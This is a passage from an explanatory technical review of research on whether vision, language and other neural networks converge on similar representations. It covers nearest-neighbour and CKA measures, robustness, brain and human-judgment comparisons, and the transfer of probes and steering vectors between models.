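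Gröger and colleagues call their version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. But the argument from co-occurrence predicts that models agree on the similarity of all pairs of events, which their results don't support. The results don't rule out some shared global structure, however, since they still show a correlation of 0.45 and a weaker trend.

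### Millions of candidates instead of 1,024

In a small collection, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Suppose a picture shows a red sports car from the side. Among 1,024 captioned pictures, the vision model and the language model may both match it to the same other vehicle, of any kind, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two kinds of model still agree on nearest neighbours as the collection grows.

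They kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. The table gives mutual kNN between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Neighbours per query | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Most of the remaining matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as two crops of one picture a few pixels apart. But when Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the candidates, the score stayed about the same at every collection size. The models' broad groups of related items still matched, but the closest items within those groups did not.

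A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models that are not identical, so the fall in score alone isn't evidence of a difference between modalities. Koepke and colleagues therefore ran the same test on pairs of models of the same modality, with up to a million candidates. With one neighbour per query, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Models in one family share much of their training, so this is a lenient comparison, but the scores for DINOv2 and CLIP were also far steadier than those between image and text models. Over this range of collection sizes, the one-neighbour score fell by a factor of about 50 between modalities and by at most 2 within them.

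The scores also fell with larger models, with other vision and language models, and when the researchers reselected the best layers for each collection. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell. In smaller tests of up to 100,000 items, language models' agreement with a video model and an audio model followed the same pattern.

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that a score well above chance can still be very low, because identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale. But Huh and colleagues claim only that models are converging, not that they have converged, so the trend with language ability is more relevant to the hypothesis than the low score. That trend disappeared with ten neighbours per query among a million candidates, but returned with 10,000 neighbours,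 again 1% of the candidates.

Koepke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Gröger and colleagues' result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after calibration may only be agreement on broad categories. Calibration doesn't address this objection, because it removes agreement due to chance, and agreement on broad categories isn't due to chance.

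### Newer language models and multiple captions

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer models, using the original 1,024 pairs and a total of 55 language models. They fitted a line to the older models and measured how well it predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2. The newer models were those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest language model in the original study, on at least one test. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 if they are perfect and negative if they are less accurate than guessing the newer models' average agreement every time.

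The result depended on the measure of language ability. The old trend partly continued for tests of text prediction (*R*² = 0.49) and common sense (*R*² = 0.30). For tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, *R*² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58 because agreement had levelled off. Excluding models trained further after pretraining did not change this. Agreement also levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, although a better vision model of a different kind might still raise it. This is evidence against a simple rule that stronger reasoning brings language models closer to vision models, but it doesn't test what happens when both improve together.

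The original experiment paired each picture with one caption, but many captions can describe one picture, and many pictures can fit one caption. To see how this affects the score, Koepke and colleagues used real pictures with 11 generated captions each and text prompts with 12 generated images each. They added the extra captions or images gradually and counted two items as a match if they came from the same source, even if they were different captions or images.

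The scores still fell. If a prompt has 12 images, an image's closest neighbour is often another image from the same prompt, while the prompt's closest neighbour is a different prompt. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure rather than as evidence that the models differ. When the measure instead counted all neighbours within a fixed radius and treated items from the same source as one, the scores remained stable.

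### Coarse and fine structure

Koepke and colleagues studied which kinds of structure images and text share, using labelled photographs from ImageNet with captions of up to 500 words. They compared the agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and 12 language models with the agreement between vision models, which serves as a rough upper limit.

| Measure | Image–text agreement as a share of agreement between vision models |
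|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pictures | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each class | 77–85% |

Longer captions raised the scores only up to about 100 to 250 words, even though language models agreed closely with one another at every length. If missing detail were the only obstacle, the scores should have kept rising as the captions became richer.

CKA and RSA differ so much here because CKA gives most weight to the largest principal components. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when computed on only their top three components. Including all the components lowered RSA to 0.55 but lowered CKA by only 0.01. For two models of the same modality, adding the smaller components lowered RSA by at most 0.02. The smaller components therefore contain structure that models of the same modality share but that vision and language models do not share with each other.

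Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but arrange finer details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular species perceives it. A tick relies on heat and a bat on echoes, for example, and the worlds they perceive may overlap only in part.

RSA is closer to its ceiling within classes than over all pictures, which doesn't fit this account neatly. If agreement simply declined with finer detail, we would expect the opposite. The result for the largest components is better evidence for the distinction, though a small component need not correspond to a fine detail in the everyday sense.

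The captions also matter to the dispute over global structure. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the captions of the original 1,024 pictures with generated ones, calibrated CKA between images and text rose from 0.66 for the shortest new captions to 0.82 for longer ones. Short, uninformative captions may therefore explain much of the weak global agreement in earlier tests. These figures don't show whether agreement increases with language ability, as Gröger and colleagues tested, when the captions are better.

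### Links without distances

You et al. object to the comparison between local and global measures for a different reason. Mutual kNN is local and compares only which inputs are neighbors, while CKA is global and depends on how similar the inputs are. Because the measures differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all *n* inputs, directly or through other inputs. It always has *n* − 1 links, so if $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the trees for two representations, their agreement is

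$$\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

They then made both this measure and mutual kNN sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *D* is the length of the link in each representation, adjusted for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. (This τ is unrelated to the threshold in null calibration.) If the lengths are 0.5 and 0.6, the weight is 0.83 for τ = 1, 0.16 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

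You et al. compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the calibration from Gröger et al. Without weights, all the pairs agreed more than expected by chance on both measures, and agreement generally rose with model size. The next table shows how much of the average agreement remained with each weight.

| τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
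| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. You et al. therefore put more emphasis on the trend with model size, which also weakened as τ fell. The local and global scores declined at nearly the same rate until the test became very strict. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of model pairs still agreed significantly on neighbours, but only 40.2% did on the tree. The pattern was similar with another definition of distance and with video and text.

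They conclude that the main contrast is between links and distances, rather than between local and global structure. But at least half of the spanning tree's links are local, because the tree must include the link from every input to its nearest neighbour. This probably explains part of the high rank correlation (0.968) between the two unweighted scores. Comparing only the remaining links would better test global structure.

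Their main image–text analysis also uses ten neighbours and the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as the original study, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to it. With so few items, a shared link may mean only that two pictures belong to the same broad category. The tree has the same weakness, because adding items between two linked pictures can replace their link with a chain of shorter ones. The test supports agreement on coarse links at most until someone repeats it on a much larger collection.

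### The competing interpretations

The results are more compatible than the names of the hypotheses suggest.

| Interpretation | What models increasingly share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic | One statistical model of reality | Low scores, and weaker trends in global geometry after calibration |
| Aristotelian | Local neighbourhoods | Neighbours in a small collection may not be close |
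| Coarse overlap | Broad categories | Agreement within classes is closer to its ceiling than agreement overall |
| Links without distances | Which items are linked, locally and globally | Uses the small collection, and the tree includes many local links |

All four groups find more agreement between images and text than expected by chance. The coarse interpretation has the most support, because it also explains why agreement holds steady when measured over the closest 1% of candidates but collapses when measured over the ten closest. There is good evidence that agreement on coarse structure rose with ability among older language models, but the evidence that it has kept rising in newer ones is mixed. There is little evidence of convergence on finer structure.

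Huh and colleagues had already acknowledged the one-to-one assumption, the weak CKA results and the low maximum score in their original paper. The weaker version of the hypothesis, in which shared information limits how far models agree, is consistent with low agreement on short captions. It is harder to reconcile with the results for long captions, where agreement stops rising well below the level found between models of the same modality.

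### Similar structure and what it represents

Even perfect agreement between models would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) distinguishes the engineering sense of "representation", an internal encoding that a model can use, from the philosophical sense, a state that is about something. Landau and Keren argue that Huh and colleagues move from the first sense to the second when they interpret agreement between models as convergence on reality.

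Their main argument draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, in which case the horse is a mistake. It could also represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case there is no mistake. Or it could represent the pattern of light that both produce. The state's correlations with the input fit all three descriptions. A second system with the same correlations would raise the same problem, so agreement between the two can't solve it.

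One response, teleosemantics, is that a state's content depends on its function. In the classical version, the function comes from evolution, which would exclude AI models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can acquire functions through learning and feedback. On this view, researchers would have to find out which internal states help a model succeed at a task, and how later parts of the model use them.

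The objection is strong against the claim that models are discovering the structure of reality. Landau and Keren acknowledge that it doesn't affect the weaker claim that models learn similar statistics. The argument from co-occurrence requires only the weaker claim, because Huh and colleagues let an "event" be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. But they also link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful science comes closer to the truth, and that link requires an account of what the models' states are about.

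Landau and Keren suggest that research on circuits could help provide one by identifying which components carry information and which use it. Lists of nearest neighbours can't do this, because they show how a layer arranges its inputs but not which parts of that arrangement affect the model's output.

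## What raises agreement between models, and between models and people

The vision and language models in the image–text experiments differed in architecture, size, training data and objective, so those experiments can't show which of these factors made the models more alike. Other studies vary one factor and hold the rest as constant as they can. Some measure agreement between models, and others measure how well models agree with human brains or human judgments.

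### Architecture, objective, scale and data

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, ranging from everyday objects to medical scans. The researchers calculated CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores between datasets to test whether the pairs that agreed most on one also agreed most on another. This correlation, which the paper calls consistency, averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

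Similarity scores can be consistent across datasets even when models agree less on one dataset than on another. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on flowers and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on medical scans. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although every pair agrees less on the scans.

The training objective had the clearest effect. Models that learned from captioned pictures agreed most with one another, whatever their architecture. Self-supervised models, which learn from pictures alone, had the most consistent scores. Scores between caption-trained models and classifiers trained on labels were the least consistent. But the effects of objective and data are hard to separate in this sample, because all the models trained on the largest datasets had learned from captions. As a check, the researchers selected a convolutional network and a large transformer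 for each of the three objectives, and found much the same pattern for both architectures. This check separates objective from architecture but not from data, because the caption-trained convolutional network had learned from about 400 million pictures and the self-supervised one only from ImageNet.

Architecture mattered less. Convolutional networks and transformers were about equally consistent, and comparisons between the two types were only slightly less consistent. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured, across 69 architectures, how often a small change to a picture that fools one network also fools another. By this measure, changing the architecture made more difference than changing the starting weights, learning rate or weight penalty. Architecture may therefore affect a network's weaknesses more than the overall geometry of its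 representations.

Models of similar size had more consistent scores than models of very different sizes, but size also had a smaller effect than the objective. The study did not correct for the effect of width on CKA that Gröger and colleagues described.

To isolate the effect of training data, the researchers compared two versions of each of four convolutional architectures, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. The versions trained on places were more consistent with one another. Each group has only six pairs of models, so the individual correlations are imprecise. The paper suggests that narrower data leaves fewer good solutions. If so, models can become alike by specialising, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence among models that can do many things.

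The link between accuracy and agreement also depended on the test pictures. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, two models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. The link was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Pictures with varied backgrounds may let models succeed with different strategies.

### Robust training

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist such changes. For each training picture *x* with label *y*, it searches for the most harmful change δ within a limit ε, then trains the network **f** on the altered picture:

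$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(\mathbf{f}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

A larger ε produces a more robust network, usually with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

*If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) reports that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust. It also argues that ordinary pictures make networks look more similar than they are. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, illustrates this with one network that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails. Most cat pictures show both, so CKA would be high even though the networks rely on different features. His solution, image inversion, has three steps:

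1. Choose a target picture, such as a cat, and a starting picture from another class, such as a toucan.
2. Adjust the toucan's pixels until the first network's activations, in the layer before the output, are close to those for the cat.
3. Give the adjusted picture to both networks and compare their activations.

Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, CKA, a measure of representational similarity, averaged 0.67 on ordinary pictures and was much lower on inverted ones, which are altered to match a different picture's representation in one network. For example, a picture of a toucan can be altered until one network represents it as a cat. If that network recognizes cats only by their tails, the toucan gains a tail but no ears, so a second network that also looks for ears doesn't respond to it as a cat. Making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture.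 Jones proposes a modified universality hypothesis, in which diverse architectures learn similar features if training constrains them enough.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found a similar pattern with a closely related method. On CIFAR-10, ResNets had much in common after either type of training. Networks from different families also had much in common after adversarial training.

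In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the hypothesis on more datasets and with four similarity measures instead of CKA alone. They compared seven architectures on ImageNet, four on a 100-class subset of it and seven on CIFAR-10. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, all four measures rose with robustness. On the other two datasets, only the overlap between nearest neighbours correlated significantly with robustness. On inverted pictures, representations became more alike on all three datasets.

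On average, two networks gave the same answer to ordinary pictures less often as they became more robust. Lower accuracy may explain part of this drop, since wrong answers can differ from one another. One ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 75.8% without adversarial training to 62.8% at the highest ε. Agreement did rise relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allow, but Klabunde and colleagues consider the bottom of that range unrealistic.

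The disagreement between the robust networks came from their final layers. Replacing each final layer with a new linear classifier, trained the same way for every network, made most pairs agree more often, even though it lowered their accuracy. The robust networks therefore had similar representations, but their original final layers used them differently.

Image inversion may also exaggerate the effect of robustness. In Klabunde and colleagues' examples, inverted pictures from ordinary networks look almost identical to the starting picture, because tiny changes are enough to imitate the target's activations. If the starting picture shows a toucan, a second network would still respond to it as a toucan. Pairs of ordinary networks may therefore score low because they are vulnerable to different tiny changes, rather than because they have learned different recognisable features. Adversarial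 training is designed to remove these vulnerabilities.

### Shared attributes and linear structure

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account of what models agree on. They propose that every model represents an input as a sum of directions for its attributes:

$$\mathbf{f}(x)=\mathbf{A}\big(\mathbf{z}(x)\odot\mathbf{m}(x)\big)+\boldsymbol{\eta}(x)$$

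The list **z**(*x*) contains a one for each attribute the input has and a zero for each one it lacks. This list is the same for all models, but everything else can differ. The columns of **A** are the attributes' directions, **m**(*x*) contains their strengths, ⊙ multiplies **m**(*x*) and **z**(*x*) entry by entry, and **η**(*x*) is noise.

Suppose a violin is man-made, wooden, stringed and small, and a cello is the same except that it is large. A truck shares only "man-made" with the violin. Assume also that the attributes' directions are at right angles, that there is no noise, and that each object has four attributes of strength 0.5. The violin's similarity is then 0.75 to the cello and 0.25 to the truck. Another model might give the instruments' three shared attributes a strength of 0.55 each, which changes the similarities to about 0.91 and 0.28. The cello is still the violin's nearest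 neighbour, but the distances have changed. This would explain why Gröger and colleagues found stronger evidence of convergence for neighbourhoods than for global geometry.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the account on 24 text, image and image–text models. They trained an SAE on each representation and measured mutual kNN between the SAEs' activations. Agreement was usually higher than between the original representations, especially when one model processed images and the other text. However, they discarded latents that were active on more than 10% of inputs, and removing such common components could raise agreement even if sparsity played no part. When they instead subtracted the mean from each original representation and rescaled the vectors, agreement rose for every pair of models.

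The account also predicts more noise for things models have rarely seen. Language models and text-embedding models did agree more on common English words than on rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency. Errors in statistical estimates shrink in the same way, so a word 100 times rarer should have ten times as much noise. The trend remained when the researchers used only words that every model treats as a single token, or only one part of speech.

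They also used 15 properties of each pair of models to predict agreement across 435 pairs of representations. Agreement tended to be higher when both models were trained on a lot of text or images, when both were recent, and when both represented text. These properties often go together, so the analysis can't show which of them causes agreement. The largest model had 4 billion parameters.

This account is an alternative to Huh and colleagues' argument from co-occurrence. Bangachev and colleagues object that the argument requires vectors with at most a few thousand dimensions to reproduce the co-occurrence of billions of items, and they know of no evidence that this is possible. Their own evidence is consistent with models sharing a set of attributes, but it does not show that all models use the same set.

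### Predicting brain activity

Studies of the brain often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers show people pictures or text, give the same material to a model and fit a linear map from the model's activations to each voxel's response:

$$\hat{y}_v(x)=\mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)+b_v$$

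The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, usually on material not used to fit the weights **w**ᵥ and constant *b*ᵥ. This approach, called an encoding model, is the most common one. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies of language models, and 22 of them used it.

In 2024, Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models in groups that differed mainly in one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted responses in the visual cortex about equally well, as did models with different objectives. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference. In the study of consistency between models, the objective mattered most, but that study compared models with each other rather than with the brain.

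In 2025, Raugel and colleagues trained their own versions of one self-supervised model, DINOv3, varying its size, the amount of training and the type of image (everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells). They compared the models with brain activity recorded by fMRI and by magnetoencephalography, which tracks the timing of brain activity through its magnetic fields. All three factors affected how closely the models resembled the brain, and they interacted. The largest models trained on the greatest number of everyday photographs came closest. Models came to resemble early visual areas first and needed much more training to resemble the prefrontal cortex. Because the models shared a design and objective, these results are stronger evidence about what causes the similarity than comparisons of models released by different developers.

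For language models, the effect of size is disputed. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Antonello and colleagues in which brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about the same amount. But larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give the linear map more weights to fit. To control for this, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

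More text and better prediction don't always help either. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in next-word prediction did not raise brain scores. Training on instructions raised them by an average of 6% in one study of 25 models, but another study found no significant benefit after controlling for size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence with scale, but Lin and colleagues' result makes this doubtful, at least for studies without an untrained control.

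### Whether a high brain score means similar representations

A linear map can hide large differences in geometry because its weights can undo any stretching of the activations. Conwell and colleagues found that many models with clearly different representations had similarly high brain scores, and suggested that the usual methods are too flexible.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, add that an average score over a large part of the brain can hide differences. Two models could each explain a different half of the variation and still receive the same score. Scores also depend on the choice of pictures, and they cite a study in which networks that predicted responses to natural scenes well failed on unfamiliar synthetic images. They also note that models rarely reach the noise ceiling, the best score that the reliability of the recordings allows,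 so people share some structure that the models lack.

RSA avoids flexible weights but can be too strict, since a brain area might contain the same information as a model but weight its components differently. A high brain score is good evidence that a model contains linearly readable information about a voxel's responses, but weak evidence that the model and the brain organise that information in the same way.

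Two other studies tested whether the parts of a representation that networks share with each other are also shared with the brain. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini and colleagues selected some sentences and pictures on which models agreed strongly and others on which they disagreed. Models predicted brain responses better for the first group. Chen and Bonner (2025) scored hundreds of thousands of individual dimensions from vision networks by how well other networks could predict them. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the most similar to human brain responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

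These results are evidence against the view that each network matches the brain in its own way. They also suggest that the match is limited, if fewer than ten dimensions account for most of it. The shared dimensions may be coarse categories, as Koepke and colleagues found for images and text. Shared experience is another possible explanation, since models agree more on familiar words and people may also respond more reliably to familiar material.

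### Human similarity judgments

Researchers can also compare models with people's judgments, which don't require brain recordings. THINGS is a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and chooses the one least like the others. If the objects are a violin, a cello and a truck, choosing the truck implies that the person finds the violin and the cello the most similar pair. The third object provides context for comparing the other two, so people don't have to rate similarity on a numerical scale.

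From millions of such choices, researchers fit a vector **v** for each object, with no negative entries. The probability that a person keeps objects *i* and *j* together and rejects *k* is

$$p(i,j\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}+e^{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_k}+e^{\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_k}}$$

If the dot product is 3 for the violin and the cello and 1 for each of the other two pairs, people should pick the truck as the odd one out about 79% of the time. The fitted dimensions often have an obvious meaning, such as "animal" or "food". A vision model can do the same task without further training if researchers treat the pair with the most similar activations as its choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

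Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this test to many vision models in 2023. Size and architecture had almost no effect on how well the models matched people, while training data and objective had much larger effects. Models represented food and animals well but did worse with concepts such as royalty and sport. A linear map fitted to human choices from one dataset substantially improved the match on two other datasets. The models therefore contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people.

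Muttenthaler and colleagues later changed the models themselves. They trained a teacher model to imitate human judgments, used it to judge the similarity of many more pictures, and fine-tuned other vision models to match those judgments. The fine-tuned models predicted human judgments better and also did better on several other tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Training can therefore increase agreement with people, but this result is not evidence that models converge on human concepts without being trained to.

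Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether human-like dimensions appear without such training. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from a language model and a multimodal model, and fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices. Many of these dimensions were easy to interpret and resembled those fitted to human choices. They were also related to activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

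The dimensions came from the models' answers rather than their activations, so they describe behaviour. Models could give these answers using different internal features. Both models had learned from large amounts of human writing, which describes how people group objects. The result is therefore better evidence that models learn human concepts from human data than that any capable system would form them.

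### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues use this reliance on human data to challenge universality more broadly. People take the photographs, write the captions and choose the tasks, and many architectures borrow ideas from human vision. Models may agree with one another and with people because they all learn under similar, human-centred conditions.

Like Koepke and colleagues, Bosch and colleagues use the idea of an *Umwelt*, but they apply it to animals and people as well as models. They hypothesize that a system's representations depend on what it can sense, understand and act on. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor to our three. Senses, bodies, goals and energy supplies constrain what is worth representing. An artificial network's constraints include its architecture, data and objective.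 Systems with overlapping constraints should have partly similar representations, and no single representation is best for every system.

Bosch and colleagues describe universality as the view that a capable system approaches the one best representation, so any remaining differences are errors peculiar to that system. They argue instead that many differences are systematic and useful. As evidence, they cite differences between species and the tendency of vision models to recognise objects by texture, while people rely more on shape.

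Differences between species are strong evidence against the claim that all successful systems share one complete representation. They are weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues' version, in which systems can agree only to the extent that they receive the same information, because a bee and a person receive different information about a flower. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a larger brain and more data still wouldn't develop human representations, because its needs would be different, but they acknowledge that this is a theoretical prediction.

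Bosch and colleagues' account doesn't easily explain differences between networks that vary only in random seed. They list random starting weights among the causes of systematic differences, but these networks have the same architecture, data and objective. Different constraints can't explain their differences unless starting weights count as a constraint. If they do, the list of constraints becomes so long that it could explain almost any pattern of agreement after the fact.

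The hypothesis is easier to test if researchers specify in advance which constraints should matter. Bosch and colleagues propose training models on less human-centred data, such as echolocation or smell, and with a wider range of architectures and objectives. Universality predicts that such models will approach the same representations as current ones once they are capable enough. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts separate clusters, each with its own shared representations. Raugel and colleagues found that models trained on everyday photographs most closely resemble the human brain. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis, but they compared the models only with human brains. A stronger test would also compare them with the brains of animals whose senses and needs differ from ours.

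## Probes, steering vectors and safety-relevant directions across model families

Researchers who monitor or steer a language model usually work with one concept at a time, such as whether a statement is true. Overall similarity scores don't measure whether two models represent that concept in the same way, so researchers use more specific tests. A recurrence test applies the same method to several models and checks whether it finds a working direction for the concept in each. A transfer test converts a direction from one model into the coordinates of another and checks whether it still works.

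A direction that transfers between models is stronger evidence for shared features than directions found separately in each. A method could find a "truth" direction in two models even if one direction tracks truth and the other tracks familiar phrasing. If a direction from one model still works in the other after a conversion fitted without labelled examples of the concept, the two models probably relate the concept to the rest of their activations in a similar way.

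### Converting steering vectors and probes

Let **h**_A and **h**_B be the activation vectors of models A and B for the same text. Researchers run both models on neutral text, such as Wikipedia articles, and fit a linear map in each direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_B\approx\mathbf{M}\mathbf{h}_A+\mathbf{m},\qquad \mathbf{h}_A\approx\mathbf{N}\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{n}$$

They fit both maps because the two models usually have different numbers of dimensions, in which case **M** has no inverse.

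Adding a steering vector **δ** to **h**_A changes the mapped vector by

$$\big(\mathbf{M}(\mathbf{h}_A+\boldsymbol{\delta})+\mathbf{m}\big)-\big(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{h}_A+\mathbf{m}\big)=\mathbf{M}\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

A steering vector therefore goes through the forward map **M**. A probe **w** is different, because it turns activations into a score, **w**·**h**_A. To calculate this score in model B, we have to estimate **h**_A from **h**_B with the reverse map:

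$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_A\approx\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{N}\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{n})=(\mathbf{N}^\top\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{n}$$

The converted probe is **N**ᵀ**w**, the transpose of the reverse map applied to **w**. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher.

Suppose model A has one unit for how positive a review is and another for how long it is. In model B, the first unit is the sum of the two and the second is length. The maps are then

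$$\mathbf{M}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{N}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short positive review | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Long neutral review | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Steering vector for positivity | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Probe for positivity | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

In model A, the same vector works as a steering vector and as a probe. In model B, the steering vector is still (1, 0), but the probe has to subtract length to give the two reviews the same scores as in model A, 1 and 0. If we had transformed the probe with **M** instead, it would have stayed at (1, 0) and given the neutral review a score of 2 and the other a score of 1.

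The two rules give the same vector if the map is a rotation, because the reverse of a rotation is its transpose.

### Two sizes of the same model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved directions between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair, they trained two maps together on web text, one to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's and one to do the reverse, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

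Moving an SAE requires both rules, because a latent's encoder direction **w**ᵢ works like a probe and its decoder direction **d**ᵢ works like a steering vector. To move an SAE from the small model A to the larger model B, the researchers replaced

$$\mathbf{w}_i\to\mathbf{N}^\top\mathbf{w}_i,\qquad \mathbf{d}_i\to\mathbf{M}\mathbf{d}_i$$

and adjusted the constants. The result is the same as mapping B's activations into A, applying A's SAE, and mapping the reconstruction back.

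The transferred SAEs were much less accurate than the originals. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 17% to 52% for Pythia, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. Some loss is unavoidable because the transferred directions can't span more dimensions than the smaller model has.

They were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even counting the computation used for the maps. This comparison assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. The researchers estimate that training it takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the large model's SAE, so the method saves computation only for people who want SAEs for both sizes.

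On average across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the activations of Pythia-70M were about as accurate on Pythia-160M as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes built from a few transferred SAE latents also worked on most tasks, but they did badly on the code and language tasks until the researchers retrained them.

Chen and colleagues tried to steer the two Gemma models into answering in another language. Each steering vector was the mean activation on text in that language minus the mean activation on English text. The table shows how often the models answered in the target language across 163 prompts, none of which asked for it.

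| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

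Transfer into the smaller model also failed for Bulgarian, Estonian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Slovene, with success rates of at most 2%. Transfer into the larger model failed for Bulgarian, Estonian, Finnish, Slovak and Slovene, although the larger model's own vectors for these languages worked 17% to 40% of the time. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the larger model's own vectors worked less than 10% of the time, while the transferred ones worked more than half the time. So a model's own vector is not always a good standard for judging a transferred one.

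Transfer worked better for languages more common in web text. The maps were also trained on web text, so they may have had too few examples of the rarer languages. The failures are therefore weak evidence that the two models represent those languages differently. Steering towards particular answer formats also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the maps' training text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

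They also found that latents for sentence structure transferred more consistently than latents for meaning, which tended to transfer either well or badly. One latent that turned off an attention head in GPT-2 small also turned off a head in GPT-2 medium. This is some evidence for a shared circuit, but the latent also increased another head's activity in the larger model.

### Versions with the same pretraining

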